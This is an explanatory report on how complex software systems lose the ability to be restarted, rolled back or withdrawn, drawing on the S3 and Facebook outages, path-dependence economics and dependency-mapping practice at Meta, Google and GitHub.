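# Why complex software systems become hard to restart, undo or turn off, and how to keep them reversible

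## What it means for software to become hard to restart, undo or remove

As large software systems grow through thousands of small changes, the people who run them can lose the ability to reverse what they have built. The system still works, but nobody knows how long it would take to start it again from nothing, whether an earlier version would still run, or what else would stop if the system were removed. A company can run a system well for years before discovering this, usually during an outage, as Amazon did when its S3 storage service failed on 28 February 2017.

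### The S3 outage of 28 February 2017

S3 stores files for other companies' websites and programs. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, runs it in several regions, each a group of data centres in one part of the world. The failure hit the Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017) describes the sequence of events. At 9:37 a.m. Pacific time, a member of the S3 team who was investigating a slow billing system ran a command meant to take a few servers out of service. One of the inputs was wrong, so the command removed more servers than intended, including some that supported two other parts of S3.

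The index subsystem recorded where every file in the region was stored, and without it S3 could not read, list, store or delete anything. The placement subsystem found room for new files and needed the index to work properly. Both had lost so many servers that they needed a full restart. By 12:26 p.m. the index had enough capacity to handle requests to read, list and delete files, and by 1:18 it had fully recovered. Placement could begin recovering only once the index was working, and it finished at 1:54, four hours and seventeen minutes after the typing error.

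ThousandEyes (2017), which monitors internet services from outside, measured a complete outage from 9:40 a.m. to 12:36 p.m. These times match Amazon's account to within about ten minutes. ThousandEyes saw disruptions at Quora and Coursera, among other services. *Here’s Why Amazon’s Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week* (King, 2017) also lists the workplace tools Slack and Trello.

AWS had designed S3 to survive the loss of a good deal of capacity, and its engineers had routinely removed and replaced servers since the service began. But in the larger regions they had not completely restarted the index or the placement subsystem "for many years." S3 had grown enormously in that time, and the restart, together with the safety checks on the index's records, took hours, which was longer than AWS expected. The operators had hardly any practice at a full restart, and whatever they had learned from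 the last one applied to a much smaller S3.

AWS changed the tool so that it removes servers more slowly and cannot take any subsystem below its minimum capacity. This makes the same accident less likely but doesn't make a restart faster. To speed up restarts, AWS brought forward a plan to divide the index into smaller partitions, which it calls cells, because engineers can test the recovery of a cell more thoroughly than that of one huge index. Long recoveries still happen. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) reports that errors in the database service that failed first ended after about three hours, while the whole event lasted more than fourteen.

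### Services, state and dependencies

A *service* is a program, usually running on many machines, that answers requests from other programs or people. S3 is a service, and for most purposes so are its index and placement subsystems.

*State* is whatever a system keeps between requests, including its databases, queues of waiting work, caches (copies of data kept close by for speed), leases (temporary claims on a resource) and configuration. A program with no state is easy to restart because it has nothing to recover. The S3 index held state, so restarting it included checking that the records were intact. State also slowed the recovery of some other AWS services, which still had to work through a backlog from the outage after S3 was back.

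One service has a *dependency* on another if it needs the other in order to work, as placement needed the index. The *control plane* is the set of services that start, place, configure and stop all the other services, and it can depend on a service it manages. In 2017, part of AWS's control plane depended on S3, so AWS had trouble launching new virtual machines while S3 was down. The tool for editing AWS's outage page also needed S3, so for two hours AWS could not update the status of individual services there and used Twitter instead. If dependencies form a loop (a *circular dependency*), no service in the loop can start first.

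### Cold start, rollback and withdrawal

A *cold start* is starting a system when none of its parts is running. *Rollback* is returning a running system to an earlier version of its code, configuration, data or model. *Withdrawal* is taking a component or model out of use, after which someone or something else must take over its work or people must do without it.

A system can have one of these properties and lack another. Suppose a shop's staff shut down the order system every night and cold-start it every morning without trouble. If an update changes the format in which the system stores addresses, and the old version cannot read the new records, the shop has lost rollback, and the staff will not discover this from the morning restart. Even if the engineers preserve rollback, the shop cannot withdraw the system if it threw away its paper order forms years ago and nobody remembers the prices.

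The S3 outage also shows that restart, rollback and withdrawal are separate abilities. Rollback would not have helped that February morning, because the trouble was missing servers and not a faulty new version. AWS could not withdraw S3, because so many other services depended on it. Recovery therefore depended on restarting, the ability AWS had exercised least. Anyone who asks whether a system is "reversible" needs to ask about each ability separately, because good evidence for one is hardly any evidence for the others.

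A system can also be hard to turn off because it acts to avoid being turned off, which is a different problem.

### Path dependence

Amazon's S3 became slow to restart through years of growth, without anyone deciding that it should. Most of that growth was presumably sensible at the time. Economists have studied something similar called *path dependence*, in which the present state of a system depends on the order of past choices and becomes harder to leave over time.

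The standard example is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, by the economic historian Paul David (1985), traces the layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged his keys by trial and error to make the typebars jam less often. Remington, the arms maker, took over manufacturing in 1873. The United States had barely more than 5,000 of these machines at the start of the 1880s, and rival designs soon eliminated the jamming. Yet the industry was settling on QWERTY by the mid-1890s, just as the technical reason for it was disappearing.

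David's explanation starts with touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and which its teachers adapted to Remington's keyboard. From then on, a typewriter was worth more to an office if trained typists could use it, which David calls technical interrelatedness. Every additional QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines a better purchase, and every machine made the training a better investment, so the costs of the whole arrangement fell as it spread. Retraining a typist on another layout was expensive, but manufacturers could alter their machines at little cost, so the machines changed to suit the typists. David mentions that the Apple IIc computer had a built-in switch that instantly changed its keyboard to the rival Dvorak layout. In this report's terms, the machine had perfect rollback, but this made no difference to the withdrawal of QWERTY because the obstacle was the typists' training.

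The economist Brian Arthur modeled the mechanism in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In a simple version of the model, newcomers arrive one at a time and choose between two options. Option A is worth 10 to a newcomer, plus 1 for each person who has already chosen it. Option B is worth 4, plus 3 for each person who has already chosen it.

| Earlier adopters | A, if all of them chose A | B, if all of them had chosen B | B, as the newcomer actually finds it |
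|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 13 | 13 | 4 |
| 10 | 20 | 34 | 4 |

The first newcomer compares 10 for A with 4 for B and picks A. The second compares 11 with 4 and picks A. After ten adopters, the next one compares 20 with 4 and picks A, although B would have been worth 34 if the first ten had picked it. B is never adopted, even though nobody in the sequence makes an error.

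In the same example, switching to B becomes more expensive as more people choose A. Suppose a sponsor wants to establish B by paying newcomers to choose it. At the start, the first newcomer needs 6 to make up the difference and the second needs 3, for a total of about 9. B is then level with A, and one more adopter puts it ahead. If the sponsor waits until ten people have chosen A, the payments are 16, 13, 10, 7, 4 and 1, for a total of 51. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the work, makes the general point that a small inducement is not enough in such cases, because somebody has to close the entire gap.

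In this example, the order of arrival does not matter because all newcomers are alike. Arthur's full model has two kinds of people, with opposite tastes, who arrive in random order. Suppose half initially value A at 4 more than B, the other half value B at 4 more than A, and each earlier adopter of an option adds 1 to its value for everyone. Once A is five adopters ahead, even people who prefer B get more from A, and everyone chooses A from then on. If B gets five ahead first, everyone chooses B instead, so chance in the order of early arrivals permanently decides which option wins.

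In software, an "adopter" is each new program that a team builds on an existing database or service. The team uses the existing system because it already has tools, documentation and colleagues who understand it. Each choice is reasonable, but it adds another program that someone will have to move if the database or service is ever removed.

### When persistence is a fault

Ten years after David's paper, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis argued in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that the survival of old systems does not show that nobody can escape them or that most of them are mistakes.

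Liebowitz and Margolis object to what Arthur's example assumes people know. Newcomers who can see the whole table and expect many others to adopt will choose B from the start, and if nobody can see the table, B is "superior" only in hindsight. A real mistake requires somebody to know that B is better but fail to profit from it, while adopters know only their own immediate payoff. Liebowitz and Margolis consider these conditions very restrictive. In a market, whoever owns B has a reason to subsidise the first users and earn the money back from later ones, and in the example above the owner needs only about 9 to do so.

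They distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects and leaving it would cost something, but the outcome is as good as any alternative. In the second, the outcome turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this when the choice was made. People may regret the choice, and it may be costly to change, but nobody made an avoidable error. In the third, the outcome is worse and also *remediable*: there is or was a feasible way to something better, and people did not take it. A change is feasible if the gain exceeds all the costs, including the cost of switching.

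David cites US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days. If those figures hold, the QWERTY keyboard would be a third-degree case. Liebowitz and Margolis dispute the keyboard history, and *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) concludes that QWERTY and its national variants were efficient adaptations to their users' needs. *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* (David, 1997) rejects the three degrees as of limited use at best for studying history and misleading for policy. That may be true for economic history, but the distinction is useful for deciding what to do about an old system, regardless of who is right about the keyboard.

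A system's age is not evidence of a mistake, and neither is the fact that no engineer would design it that way today. A firm does well to keep old equipment as long as running it costs less than buying and running new equipment. Liebowitz and Margolis classify this as first-degree path dependence. Keeping a system is a mistake only if a better alternative was, or is, worth the cost of switching.

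Before the S3 outage, AWS already knew of a better arrangement for the index, since it had planned to partition it further later in 2017. Whether the delay was a third-degree error depends on how the effort of doing the work sooner compares with the likely harm from a slow restart in the meantime. AWS started the work immediately after the outage, so its own view of that balance had evidently changed.

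The operator of an old system often knows neither figure. AWS learned how long its index took to restart only when it had to restart it. A comparison that omits such a cost because nobody has measured it will favour staying put. The costs also fall on different people. AWS would pay for the partitioning, while Slack, Trello and their users bore part of the cost of the outage. Even by Liebowitz and Margolis's own test, such a situation could contain a real fault, but establishing one requires an estimate of both costs.

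### Co-evolution and Lehman's laws

In Arthur's model, an option gains value as people adopt it, but the adopters stay the same. Software also changes its adopters. *Co-evolution* is the process in which two systems, or a system and its users, change in response to each other until neither works well without the other.

Suppose a hospital installs a program that books appointments in twenty-minute slots, to match how its clinics run. The staff give up the paper diary and plan their day around the program. They soon start using the comments box to note which patients need an interpreter. The programmers add an interpreter field at the hospital's request, and the interpreting service starts planning its rota from it. After ten years of such changes, the hospital has no way of working without the program, which has become too specialized to suit any other hospital.

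Meir Lehman began studying the process at IBM in the late 1960s, using data on successive releases of the operating system OS/360. He published three "laws of software evolution" in 1974 and had eight by 1996. They apply to what he called E-type programs, which take part in some real-world activity rather than only having to meet a fixed specification. *Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution* (Lehman, Ramil and colleagues, 1997) describes the loop behind the laws. Designers build assumptions about the world into the software. Installing and using the software changes that world, as do outside events. Some of the assumptions then stop being true, and somebody has to change the software again.

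Three of the laws bear directly on reversibility. An E-type system becomes less and less satisfactory unless people keep adapting it (the law of continuing change). Its functions must keep increasing if users are to stay content (the law of continuing growth). It also becomes more complex as it changes unless somebody works to prevent this (the law of increasing complexity). In the 1974 version of the first law, change continues until replacing the system is cheaper. Path dependence is a reason to doubt that this point must come, since the cost of replacement can rise along with the cost of upkeep.

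Lehman and colleagues tested the laws on Fastwire, a financial transaction system installed at about a hundred sites. It grew from 977 modules to 2,699 over the 21 releases they analysed. Its makers also produced special releases for single clients, and most of those additions eventually went into the product every client received. Lehman and colleagues claimed only that the Fastwire data did not contradict the laws.

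Later tests, mostly on open-source programs, give mixed results. *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) reviewed forty years of research, and every study in its comparison upheld continuing change and continuing growth. One of those studies, *Towards a better understanding of software evolution* (Neamtiu, Xie and Chen), covered 705 releases of nine projects and found that only these two laws held for all nine. This is solid support, though part of it comes from the choice of cases, because a program that people stop changing tends to drop out of use, or out of the category of E-type software, and then no longer counts against the law of continuing change.

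Most of the studies contradicted the laws that a project's work rate and the amount of new material in each release stay roughly constant. Linux, the open-source operating system, grew at an accelerating pace for years. Lehman called it an anomaly and objected that the researchers had counted lines of code, whereas he counted modules. Herraiz and colleagues answer that the two measures have given comparable results on very large collections of programs. A later study found that Linux's growth had slowed to a steady rate from release 2.5 onwards.

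The claim that software grows more complex as it ages had the least support of any in the comparison. Only one study upheld it, a qualitative review of eight projects that had no measurements to support its conclusion. In Linux, the average complexity of a function, measured by the number of separate routes through its code, has fallen over time. So an old system's code has not necessarily decayed.

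But the Linux average fell because programmers kept adding many small, simple functions, which lower the average whatever happens to the rest of the code. The average also measures only the complexity inside each function. Lehman had treated the dependencies between the parts of a program as a separate kind of complexity, and those dependencies determine whether a system can start from nothing. In S3, placement would have had to wait for the index even if every function in the index had been short and tidy.

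## Finding out what a system needs to start from nothing

Few organisations have a written record of what each part of their system needs before it can start. Tanya Reilly, who worked on low-level infrastructure at Google, gave a talk on restarting an entire company, *Have you tried turning it off and turning it on again?* (2017), and asked system administrators what would happen if all their machines restarted at that moment. The administrator who reviewed the talk for USENIX had been through a small version of this. His firm had grown from about a dozen servers to more than a hundred, and after a power cut the staff needed over four hours to bring everything back, because of dependencies (some circular) that nobody had noticed. Afterwards they mapped the dependencies and wrote down the order for switching things on, which they could have done before the power cut.

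### Making a start-up inventory

The inventory begins as a list of everything the organisation would have to bring back: services, data, credentials, build tools, documents and people. The items that are not services are easy to forget. An encrypted backup is useless without its key, as Reilly points out in an interview, *Creating better disaster recovery plans* (McDonald and Reilly, 2017). She also counts knowledge that only one person has. If a team can't test its recovery plan until a colleague returns from holiday, the system depends on that colleague. *Tracking and Controlling Microservice Dependencies*, an article by engineers at Google, describes an outage in the system that stored programmers' source code. The documentation server went down with it, so the engineer on call could read neither the code nor the instructions for the failed system.

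For each item, someone then records what it needs to start, separately from what it needs to run. A shop's website needs an email service to send receipts, but it can start without one. It may also need a scheduling program to place it on a machine, but once the website is running, the scheduler can stop without customers noticing. A map of which programs call each other in normal use would include the email service but not the scheduler. Meta asks each of its infrastructure teams what it takes to bring their service online on empty hardware, and finds that the answers do not match the map it gets by tracing normal traffic.

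Each team needs to list only what its own service needs directly. This is harder than it sounds, because updating a library (a package of ready-made code) can add a new dependency. Design documents are not much help either. Reilly's slides include an invented design document for a website that serves cat pictures. It reads sensibly, but when Reilly turns it into a plain list of pairs, the list shows that the program that chooses a picture and the program that checks whether the picture shows a cat depend on each other.

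Such a list of pairs is already a graph, and the free program Graphviz will draw it. In a small system, a person can see the loops in the drawing. For a larger one there is a mechanical method:

1. Find the items that need nothing. These can start first.
2. Cross them off every other item's list of needs. Some of those lists will now be empty, and the items they belong to can start next.
3. Repeat until no items remain, or until every remaining item needs another remaining item.

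If the method gets stuck at step 3, there is a loop. You can find it by starting at any remaining item, moving to another remaining item that it needs, and repeating from there. Only a finite number of items remain, so the path must eventually return to one it has already passed.

A copy of the inventory also has to exist outside the system it describes. After a fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon in 2025, the first count was 647 stopped systems, 96 of them damaged and 551 shut down by staff as a precaution, according to Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems*. Two weeks after the fire the government corrected the total to 709, which it could establish only after restoring N-TOPS, its internal management system, according to Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised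 to 709*. By then the centre had cleaned one of its computer rooms and could soon restart it, but many of the systems there were delayed because they were connected to the most badly burnt floor. Half of the 709 systems were working 21 days after the fire.

### A worked example

Suppose a small online shop runs six services. Storage, login and the name service run on their own machines, and a fourth service, the orchestrator, starts the other two.

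| Service | What it does | What it needs in order to start |
|---|---|---|
| Name service | Turns the name of a machine or program into its network address | Nothing; it reads a file on its own disk |
| Storage | Keeps files | Name service |
| Login | Checks passwords and permissions | Name service, storage |
| Orchestrator | Picks a machine for each program and starts it there | Name service, storage, login |
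| Database | Holds customers and orders | Name service, storage, orchestrator |
| Shop | Serves the website | Name service, login, orchestrator, database |

The method gives exactly one start order, from the top of the table to the bottom.

One night the machine running the name service breaks, and the shop is down until morning. An engineer sensibly suggests running two copies of the name service on the orchestrator, which replaces a failed program within seconds. The team makes the change and tests it by killing one copy, and the orchestrator starts a new one almost at once.

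Only the first row of the inventory changes. The name service now needs the orchestrator, so no row contains "nothing" any more and no service can start. The orchestrator cannot find its machines without the name service, and the name service cannot run until the orchestrator gives it a machine. The orchestrator also needs storage and login, which look up names too, so there are longer loops as well. The database and the shop are not in any loop, but they cannot start either.

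The team's test succeeded because the other copy of the name service was still answering requests while the orchestrator started the replacement. Every later routine restart will succeed for the same reason. Engineers can replace every machine in the company one at a time without seeing the problem, which will appear only when the orchestrator and both copies of the name service stop together, as they would in a power cut.

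### Ways to break a loop

The team could move the name service back and accept occasional problems at night, or keep the new arrangement and break the loop in one of three other ways.

| Arrangement | Start order |
|---|---|
| Before the move | Name service, storage, login, orchestrator, database, shop |
| After the move | None |
| Static copy of the addresses | Storage, login, orchestrator, name service, database, shop |
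| Separate small name server | Small name server, storage, login, orchestrator, name service, database, shop |
| Manual recovery kit | Temporary name server started by hand, then storage, login, orchestrator, name service, database, shop |

A *static copy* is a file of essential addresses on the local disk. The orchestrator, storage and login all need one. If only the orchestrator had it, storage and login would still be waiting for the name service, and the orchestrator would be waiting for them. Somebody then has to update the file whenever an address changes, and if the services read it only during a cold start, a wrong address can go unnoticed for years. Google keeps static data of this kind for its own systems. *Tracking and Controlling Microservice Dependencies* reports that the company calls the full set the "backpack", which includes compiled programs, configuration files, documentation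 and root keys.

A *separate minimal instance* is a second, small name server that runs on its own machine and holds only the addresses that storage, login and the orchestrator need. The team has to maintain one more machine and make sure no future engineer moves the server onto the orchestrator. But if the three services use the small server every day, a wrong address causes trouble immediately, while everything else is running and the address is easy to fix.

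With a *manual recovery kit*, an operator starts a temporary name server by hand, using a stored script and written instructions. The kit takes little effort until an outage, when it is slow to use. The operator must be able to use it while the login service is down. Reilly is wary of such fallbacks because they follow a different code path from normal operation, which makes them more likely to contain a bug that nobody finds until an emergency.

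The small name server looks like the best choice for a loop the team knows about, because daily use tests the server. A kit is better for loops nobody has found.

A small redesign can remove some loops. In one of the Google engineers' examples, several programs notify a controller that they have new data, and the controller then asks them for it. If they send the data along with the notification, the controller no longer needs to call them. Other loops, such as several copies of one database constantly comparing their records, are harmless provided the group can start by itself.

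A team can also guard against loops in advance by arranging services in layers and letting each service depend only on its own layer and those below. In Reilly's version, the network must start without any other service, storage may depend only on the network, and applications may depend on both. If the shop's team had placed the name service in a layer below the orchestrator, the engineer's proposal would have broken a written rule. Loops can still form within a layer, but they involve fewer services and usually a single team.

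### Meta's orchestrator and BellJar

Meta has faced the shop's problem on a far larger scale. The control plane of its orchestrator, Twine, consists of several services, including a scheduler, an allocator and a coordinator called Zelos. Nothing else in a region can start without these services, but they run on Twine themselves. Meta runs exercises in which it cuts the power to whole regions. In a 2026 account of them, it says circular dependencies pose little risk in regular operation but far more when an entire region has to start.

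To find such loops early, Meta built a test environment called BellJar. It gives a team a set of virtual machines (simulated computers) and blocks all their network traffic, including traffic between programs on the same machine. Only the basic operating system works, as in a total outage. The team supplies an *allowlist* of the production services that the test may assume are healthy, the commands an operator would type to recover the team's own service, and a check that the recovery worked. BellJar runs the commands on the empty machines and reports whether the service recovered. Meta automatically repeats the tests on new versions before they reach production. Each passing test also regenerates the written recovery instructions, so they match the commands that last worked.

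A more common test removes one service to see how another is affected. This requires a list of services to remove, and Meta has thousands, including some that a team has never heard of. BellJar removes every service that isn't on an allowlist, so a dependency nobody knew about makes the test fail. Teams usually begin with all of production on the allowlist and take services off until only the necessary ones are left.

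Their findings are a good guide to where start-up dependencies come from. A routine upgrade from Python 2 to Python 3 had made recovery tools depend on obscure services. Permission checks had tied emergency tools to Meta's web front end. Logging libraries could crash the software that starts containers, the isolated packages in which most of Meta's programs run. Because DNS, the internet's system for looking up names, hardly ever fails, engineers kept forgetting that it is a service on the network. Caches hid many dependencies by still supplying old answers after the real source had gone.

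A passed test applies only to outages in which everything on the allowlist is working. In the shop, the name service would pass a test that assumed a healthy orchestrator, and the orchestrator would pass one that assumed a healthy name service. Both results would be correct, but if both services were down, neither could start. To find this loop, somebody has to join the allowlists into one graph, which Meta has begun to do across its infrastructure teams.

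Meta says the tests remove "most, if not all" dependency risks before release. For the remaining risks, it has a Twine recovery kit, which can start the services Twine runs on when Twine itself isn't working. Meta says the tests and the kit together have solved the problem. Its own word is weak evidence for this, but it has checked by cutting the power to large production regions, which few other operators have done.

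The exercises also revealed a circular dependency in the shutdown process. Meta shuts down a region's services by sending them a signal, which also stopped the orchestrator's services. That left nothing to shut down the services that had not yet received the signal. Meta now lets the orchestrator's control plane ignore the signal when a power loss causes the shutdown.

### The Facebook outage of 4 October 2021

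When Facebook (now Meta) lost its own network in 2021, it discovered how many of its repair methods needed that network. The outage lasted almost six hours, according to ThousandEyes' *4 reasons Facebook went down so badly last week*.

Facebook (2021) published a detailed account the next day. The company's data centres were connected by a private network called the backbone. During routine maintenance, a command meant to assess the backbone's capacity took down every connection in it. An auditing program should have blocked the command but had a bug. At smaller sites on the edge of the network, Facebook ran the DNS servers that the rest of the internet used to look up its addresses. Those servers stopped advertising their own addresses whenever they could not reach a data centre, a sensible precaution if one site has a bad connection. With the backbone down, all the sites did this at once,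 so nobody outside could reach the DNS servers even though they were still running.

Engineers could not connect to the data centres because both the normal network and the separate "out-of-band" network kept for emergencies were down. Many internal tools for investigating outages had also stopped working because they relied on DNS. Facebook had to send people to the buildings. The buildings are hard to enter by design, and the routers inside are hard to modify even with physical access, so activating the secure access procedures took extra time.

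Accounts differ on whether the Facebook outage also stopped the doors from working. Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* cites news reports that engineers could not get into the data centres. *Circular Dependencies Considered Harmful*, an article by a network engineer, repeats claims from Twitter that the doors could not reach the servers that check identity and that somebody had to use an angle grinder. Facebook's account attributes the delay to security procedures and does not mention failed doors. The claim that the doors depended on the network is therefore hearsay, although it is well established that the repair tools did.

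Facebook's engineers could have missed this loop if they had listed only what each service needs to start, because it ran through the equipment for repairing the network. *Tracking and Controlling Microservice Dependencies* describes such loops as the most dangerous, because the operator knows exactly what to do but cannot do it. An inventory therefore needs a repair entry for every service that covers how an engineer gets in, which login they use, and which tools and instructions must be working. Facebook had long rehearsed losing a data centre or a whole region, and it credits those drills with making the later stages of recovery go well, but it had never simulated losing the backbone.

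Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other firms' websites, had a similar loop because its staff reach its systems through its own security products. Only a handful of people could use the emergency routes, which gave access to few tools. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* describes how, after two global outages in late 2025, the company audited the tools its engineers would need in an emergency and built backup ways of authorising access to 18 key services.

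### Detecting loops automatically

GitHub, which stores source code for much of the software industry, keeps its own code on github.com. Without another copy, it would need a working github.com to repair github.com, so it keeps a mirror of the code elsewhere, along with finished copies of earlier versions. Its engineers also worried that the scripts that install changes on its machines could depend on GitHub. A script might download a tool from GitHub, run a tool already on the disk that checks GitHub for updates, or call another internal service that does either of these things. Reviewers had looked for such cases by hand and often missed them until an incident.

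GitHub's engineers could not block github.com on a database machine to see what broke, because the machine was serving customers. They solved this with eBPF, a way of running small programs inside the core of Linux. The installation script runs in a separate group of processes, and eBPF sends every name lookup from that group to a checking program. If the name is on a blocklist, the lookup fails and a log records the command responsible. Other programs on the machine are unaffected. InfoQ's *GitHub Uses eBPF to Eliminate Deployment Risks and Prevent Circular Failures* (2026) reported in April that the system was in use after a six-month rollout. GitHub expects some circular dependencies to get past it. Unlike BellJar's allowlist, a blocklist cannot catch a dependency on a name that nobody thought to list.

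At Google, each program has a list of the calls it may make to other services, and the code that opens connections checks every call against this list during normal operation. Most teams block unlisted calls in testing but only report them in production, because wrongly blocking a call could cause an outage. A list compiled from past traffic will miss calls that a program makes only when it is shutting down or crashing.

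Several research tools map dependencies by observing the system. *Retrofitting Service Dependency Discovery in Distributed Systems* (2025) presents Ripple, which reconstructs maps of existing systems and was tested on three standard demonstration applications. *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF* (2026) describes a tool that recovered 32 connections among 20 services from three minutes of traffic, without reading any configuration. However, its developers had written those services themselves and sent them requests at a steady rate. They say they have no evidence of how well the tool would handle rarely used connections, and the connections a service makes at start-up are rarely used.

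*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) goes on to compute a restart order. Given a failing service, its method takes recent records of which services called which and groups services that depend on each other in a loop. It then restarts each group after the groups it calls. This suits repairing part of a live system, but it could be wrong as a cold-start plan because the records come from normal traffic. The shop's website does not call the orchestrator while serving customers, so the method would leave the orchestrator out.

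*Vision* (2025) works from a model of the design instead. It sets a formal rule that the design must have no loops, then checks for violations with a solver, a program that searches for arrangements satisfying such rules. The solver can propose removing a connection but not adding one, so it could identify the shop's loop but would not suggest a second name server.

*The Dependency Black Hole* (Zabardast, Paudel and Gonzalez-Huerta, 2026) describes a product made of 267 services, with a dense core that attracted more and more dependencies and lightly connected services around it. The study is exploratory and covers only one product, but it suggests starting a hand-compiled inventory with the core. Loops are more likely where connections are dense, and a loop in the core would stop the most services.

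### Configuration drift and hand-altered servers

An inventory can be free of loops and still fail, because some of what a system needs may exist only in the running system. Suppose an engineer fixes a fault by logging in to a server and changing a setting without recording the change. The server now differs from its documentation, and after a hundred such fixes no one can build another like it. This growing difference is called *configuration drift*. Reilly notes that somebody often builds the first installation of a system by hand, adjusting it until it works, and that this version sometimes stays in service. The organisation runs into difficulty when it tries to build a second.

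Drift can also happen without anyone changing a system by hand. Linux machines use a program called systemd-networkd to manage their network settings. Datadog's *2023-03-08 Incident* (2023) explains that, since a version released in December 2020, this program has deleted any network rules not in its own configuration each time it starts. On the machines Datadog uses to monitor other companies' software, such rules had come from elsewhere and existed only in the running system, so they were lost when the program restarted. Until then the machines had worked normally, with no sign of the problem.

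The usual remedy is *declarative configuration*. Engineers write a file describing how a server should be set up, instead of typing commands to change it. A program compares the server with the file and corrects any difference. To build a second server, they apply the same file to an empty machine.

This works only for what the file describes. Settings left out of the file can still drift, and customers' data and secret keys have to come from somewhere else. The program that applies the file also has to start, which can be a problem too. Meta's system for distributing configuration, for example, is itself controlled by configuration, and Meta recommends preparing for times when that configuration is broken. Engineers find out whether the file is complete by trying to build a working server from it.

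### Smalltalk images

Programmers using Smalltalk, a language that researchers at Xerox began developing in the 1970s, normally keep everything in the running system. The system is stored as an *image*, a file containing a snapshot of every object in memory, including the compiler and the programmer's tools. The programmer loads the image, changes the system while it runs and saves a new snapshot. Each image therefore descends from an earlier one. According to *Pharo*, by Thomas, Ducasse and colleagues, the Smalltalk-based language Pharo, which is in use today, began in 2008 from the older Squeak, which grew out of the Xerox systems.

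As a result, an image could contain objects that nobody knew how to create again. The code that had set them up might be wrong or missing, but the image still worked because the objects were already there. Smalltalk also has a circular dependency. Every object belongs to a class, and a class is also an object, so making the first class requires an existing class. *Bootstrapping Reflective Systems* (Polito, Ducasse and colleagues, 2014) describes how to rebuild a system of this kind.

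The technique is called bootstrapping. *Bootstrapping finding the missing link* (Polito, 2012) defines it as a process that generates the smallest part of a system from which one can reproduce the whole. Pharo's developers separated out a small kernel, which at one stage had 52 packages, and wrote down how to create it from source code, adding missing steps as they found them. They load everything else into this kernel. Since version 7.0 they have created every build of Pharo this way, so a missing step now shows up within days instead of decades. The process still uses an existing Pharo image as a tool, but none of its code or objects end up in the new image.

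### Compilers, reproducible builds and bootstrappable builds

Compilers have the same problem. A compiler translates the source code that people write into a program a machine can run, and many compilers are written in the language they translate. Building such a compiler from source requires an earlier copy, which was built with an earlier one. An organisation that has kept all its source code but has no working compiler may be unable to produce a running program.

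For most operators, the first safeguard is a declared build environment, a full list of the tools and libraries that go into a program. Nixpkgs, the software collection behind the Linux system NixOS, builds each package in a sandbox that blocks anything not on the package's list. A forgotten dependency makes the build fail, so this resembles a BellJar test for building software.

A *reproducible build* gives a bit-for-bit identical result whenever anyone runs it from the same source in the same environment. An operator who has lost a program can rebuild it and check the new copy against the old one's recorded fingerprint. But the build still needs a working compiler, and if somebody has tampered with the compiler, every rebuild will reproduce the tampering. Ken Thompson described this attack in his Turing Award lecture, and *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022) uses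 it to argue that reproducibility is not enough.

*Bootstrappable builds* aim to start with a very small program that people can inspect and to build everything else from it in stages, including the compiler. Guix, another system that builds Linux software from source, had to decide from the beginning how to compile the first compiler. *Functional Package Management with Guix* (2013) explains that Guix at the time shipped ready-made copies of the basic tools, including the program for unpacking the others. These came to about 250 megabytes that nobody could check by reading. To shrink them, Jan Nieuwenhuizen wrote GNU Mes, a small interpreter that can run a simple C compiler. Guix also builds its Java development kit and its Rust and OCaml compilers from source.

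One way to rebuild such a compiler is to work forward through its old versions, if they still exist and still run. Another is to write a simpler compiler for the same language, which only has to be good enough to compile the real one. mrustc, written in C++, does this for Rust, and *Debootstrapping without Archeology* (2022) presents Camlboot, which does a similar job for OCaml.

A system always needs some ready-made starting point. Nixpkgs starts from a *seed* of about twenty programs, including a C compiler, according to *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026). It then rebuilds its tools from source in several stages. The finished tools no longer refer to the seed, but tools from the seed helped build them. The machine and its operating system must also exist before the build can start.

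Most companies can recover from an outage without rebuilding the full chain from source. They can start from copies of their finished programs and compilers, kept somewhere that will survive the outage, as GitHub does with its earlier versions. The full chain matters more to people who must verify that nobody has tampered with a compiler, or who want to move their software to a new kind of processor. Neither method will recover a customer's order, which exists only in the database and its backups.

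## Restarting a system without overloading it

Besides starting services in the correct order, operators have to decide how much work to let in, because a service that easily handled its normal load before an outage may fail under the same load after a restart.

Just after a restart, the same customers cause more work than they did before. Caches are empty, so requests they would normally handle go to the database. Leases have expired, and thousands of machines need new ones at once instead of a few at a time. Jobs that arrived during the outage are waiting in queues, and programs and people who got no answer are trying again, often several times.

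An empty cache can add more load after a restart than anything else. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the system can serve 3,000 a second, because only 300 reach the database. If the cache is empty after a restart, all 3,000 reach it. The database then responds so slowly that the application stops waiting before it gets an answer to put in the cache, so the cache stays empty and the database stays overloaded.

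### Stable, vulnerable and metastable states

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) groups such cases into one class. In a *metastable failure*, a temporary shock triggers an overload, and the system's own behaviour keeps it going after the shock ends. In the *stable* state, the load is low enough that the system recovers by itself from a temporary overload. In the *vulnerable* state, the system works normally, but a large enough shock can push it into the *metastable failure* state, where it does hardly any useful work even after the shock ends.

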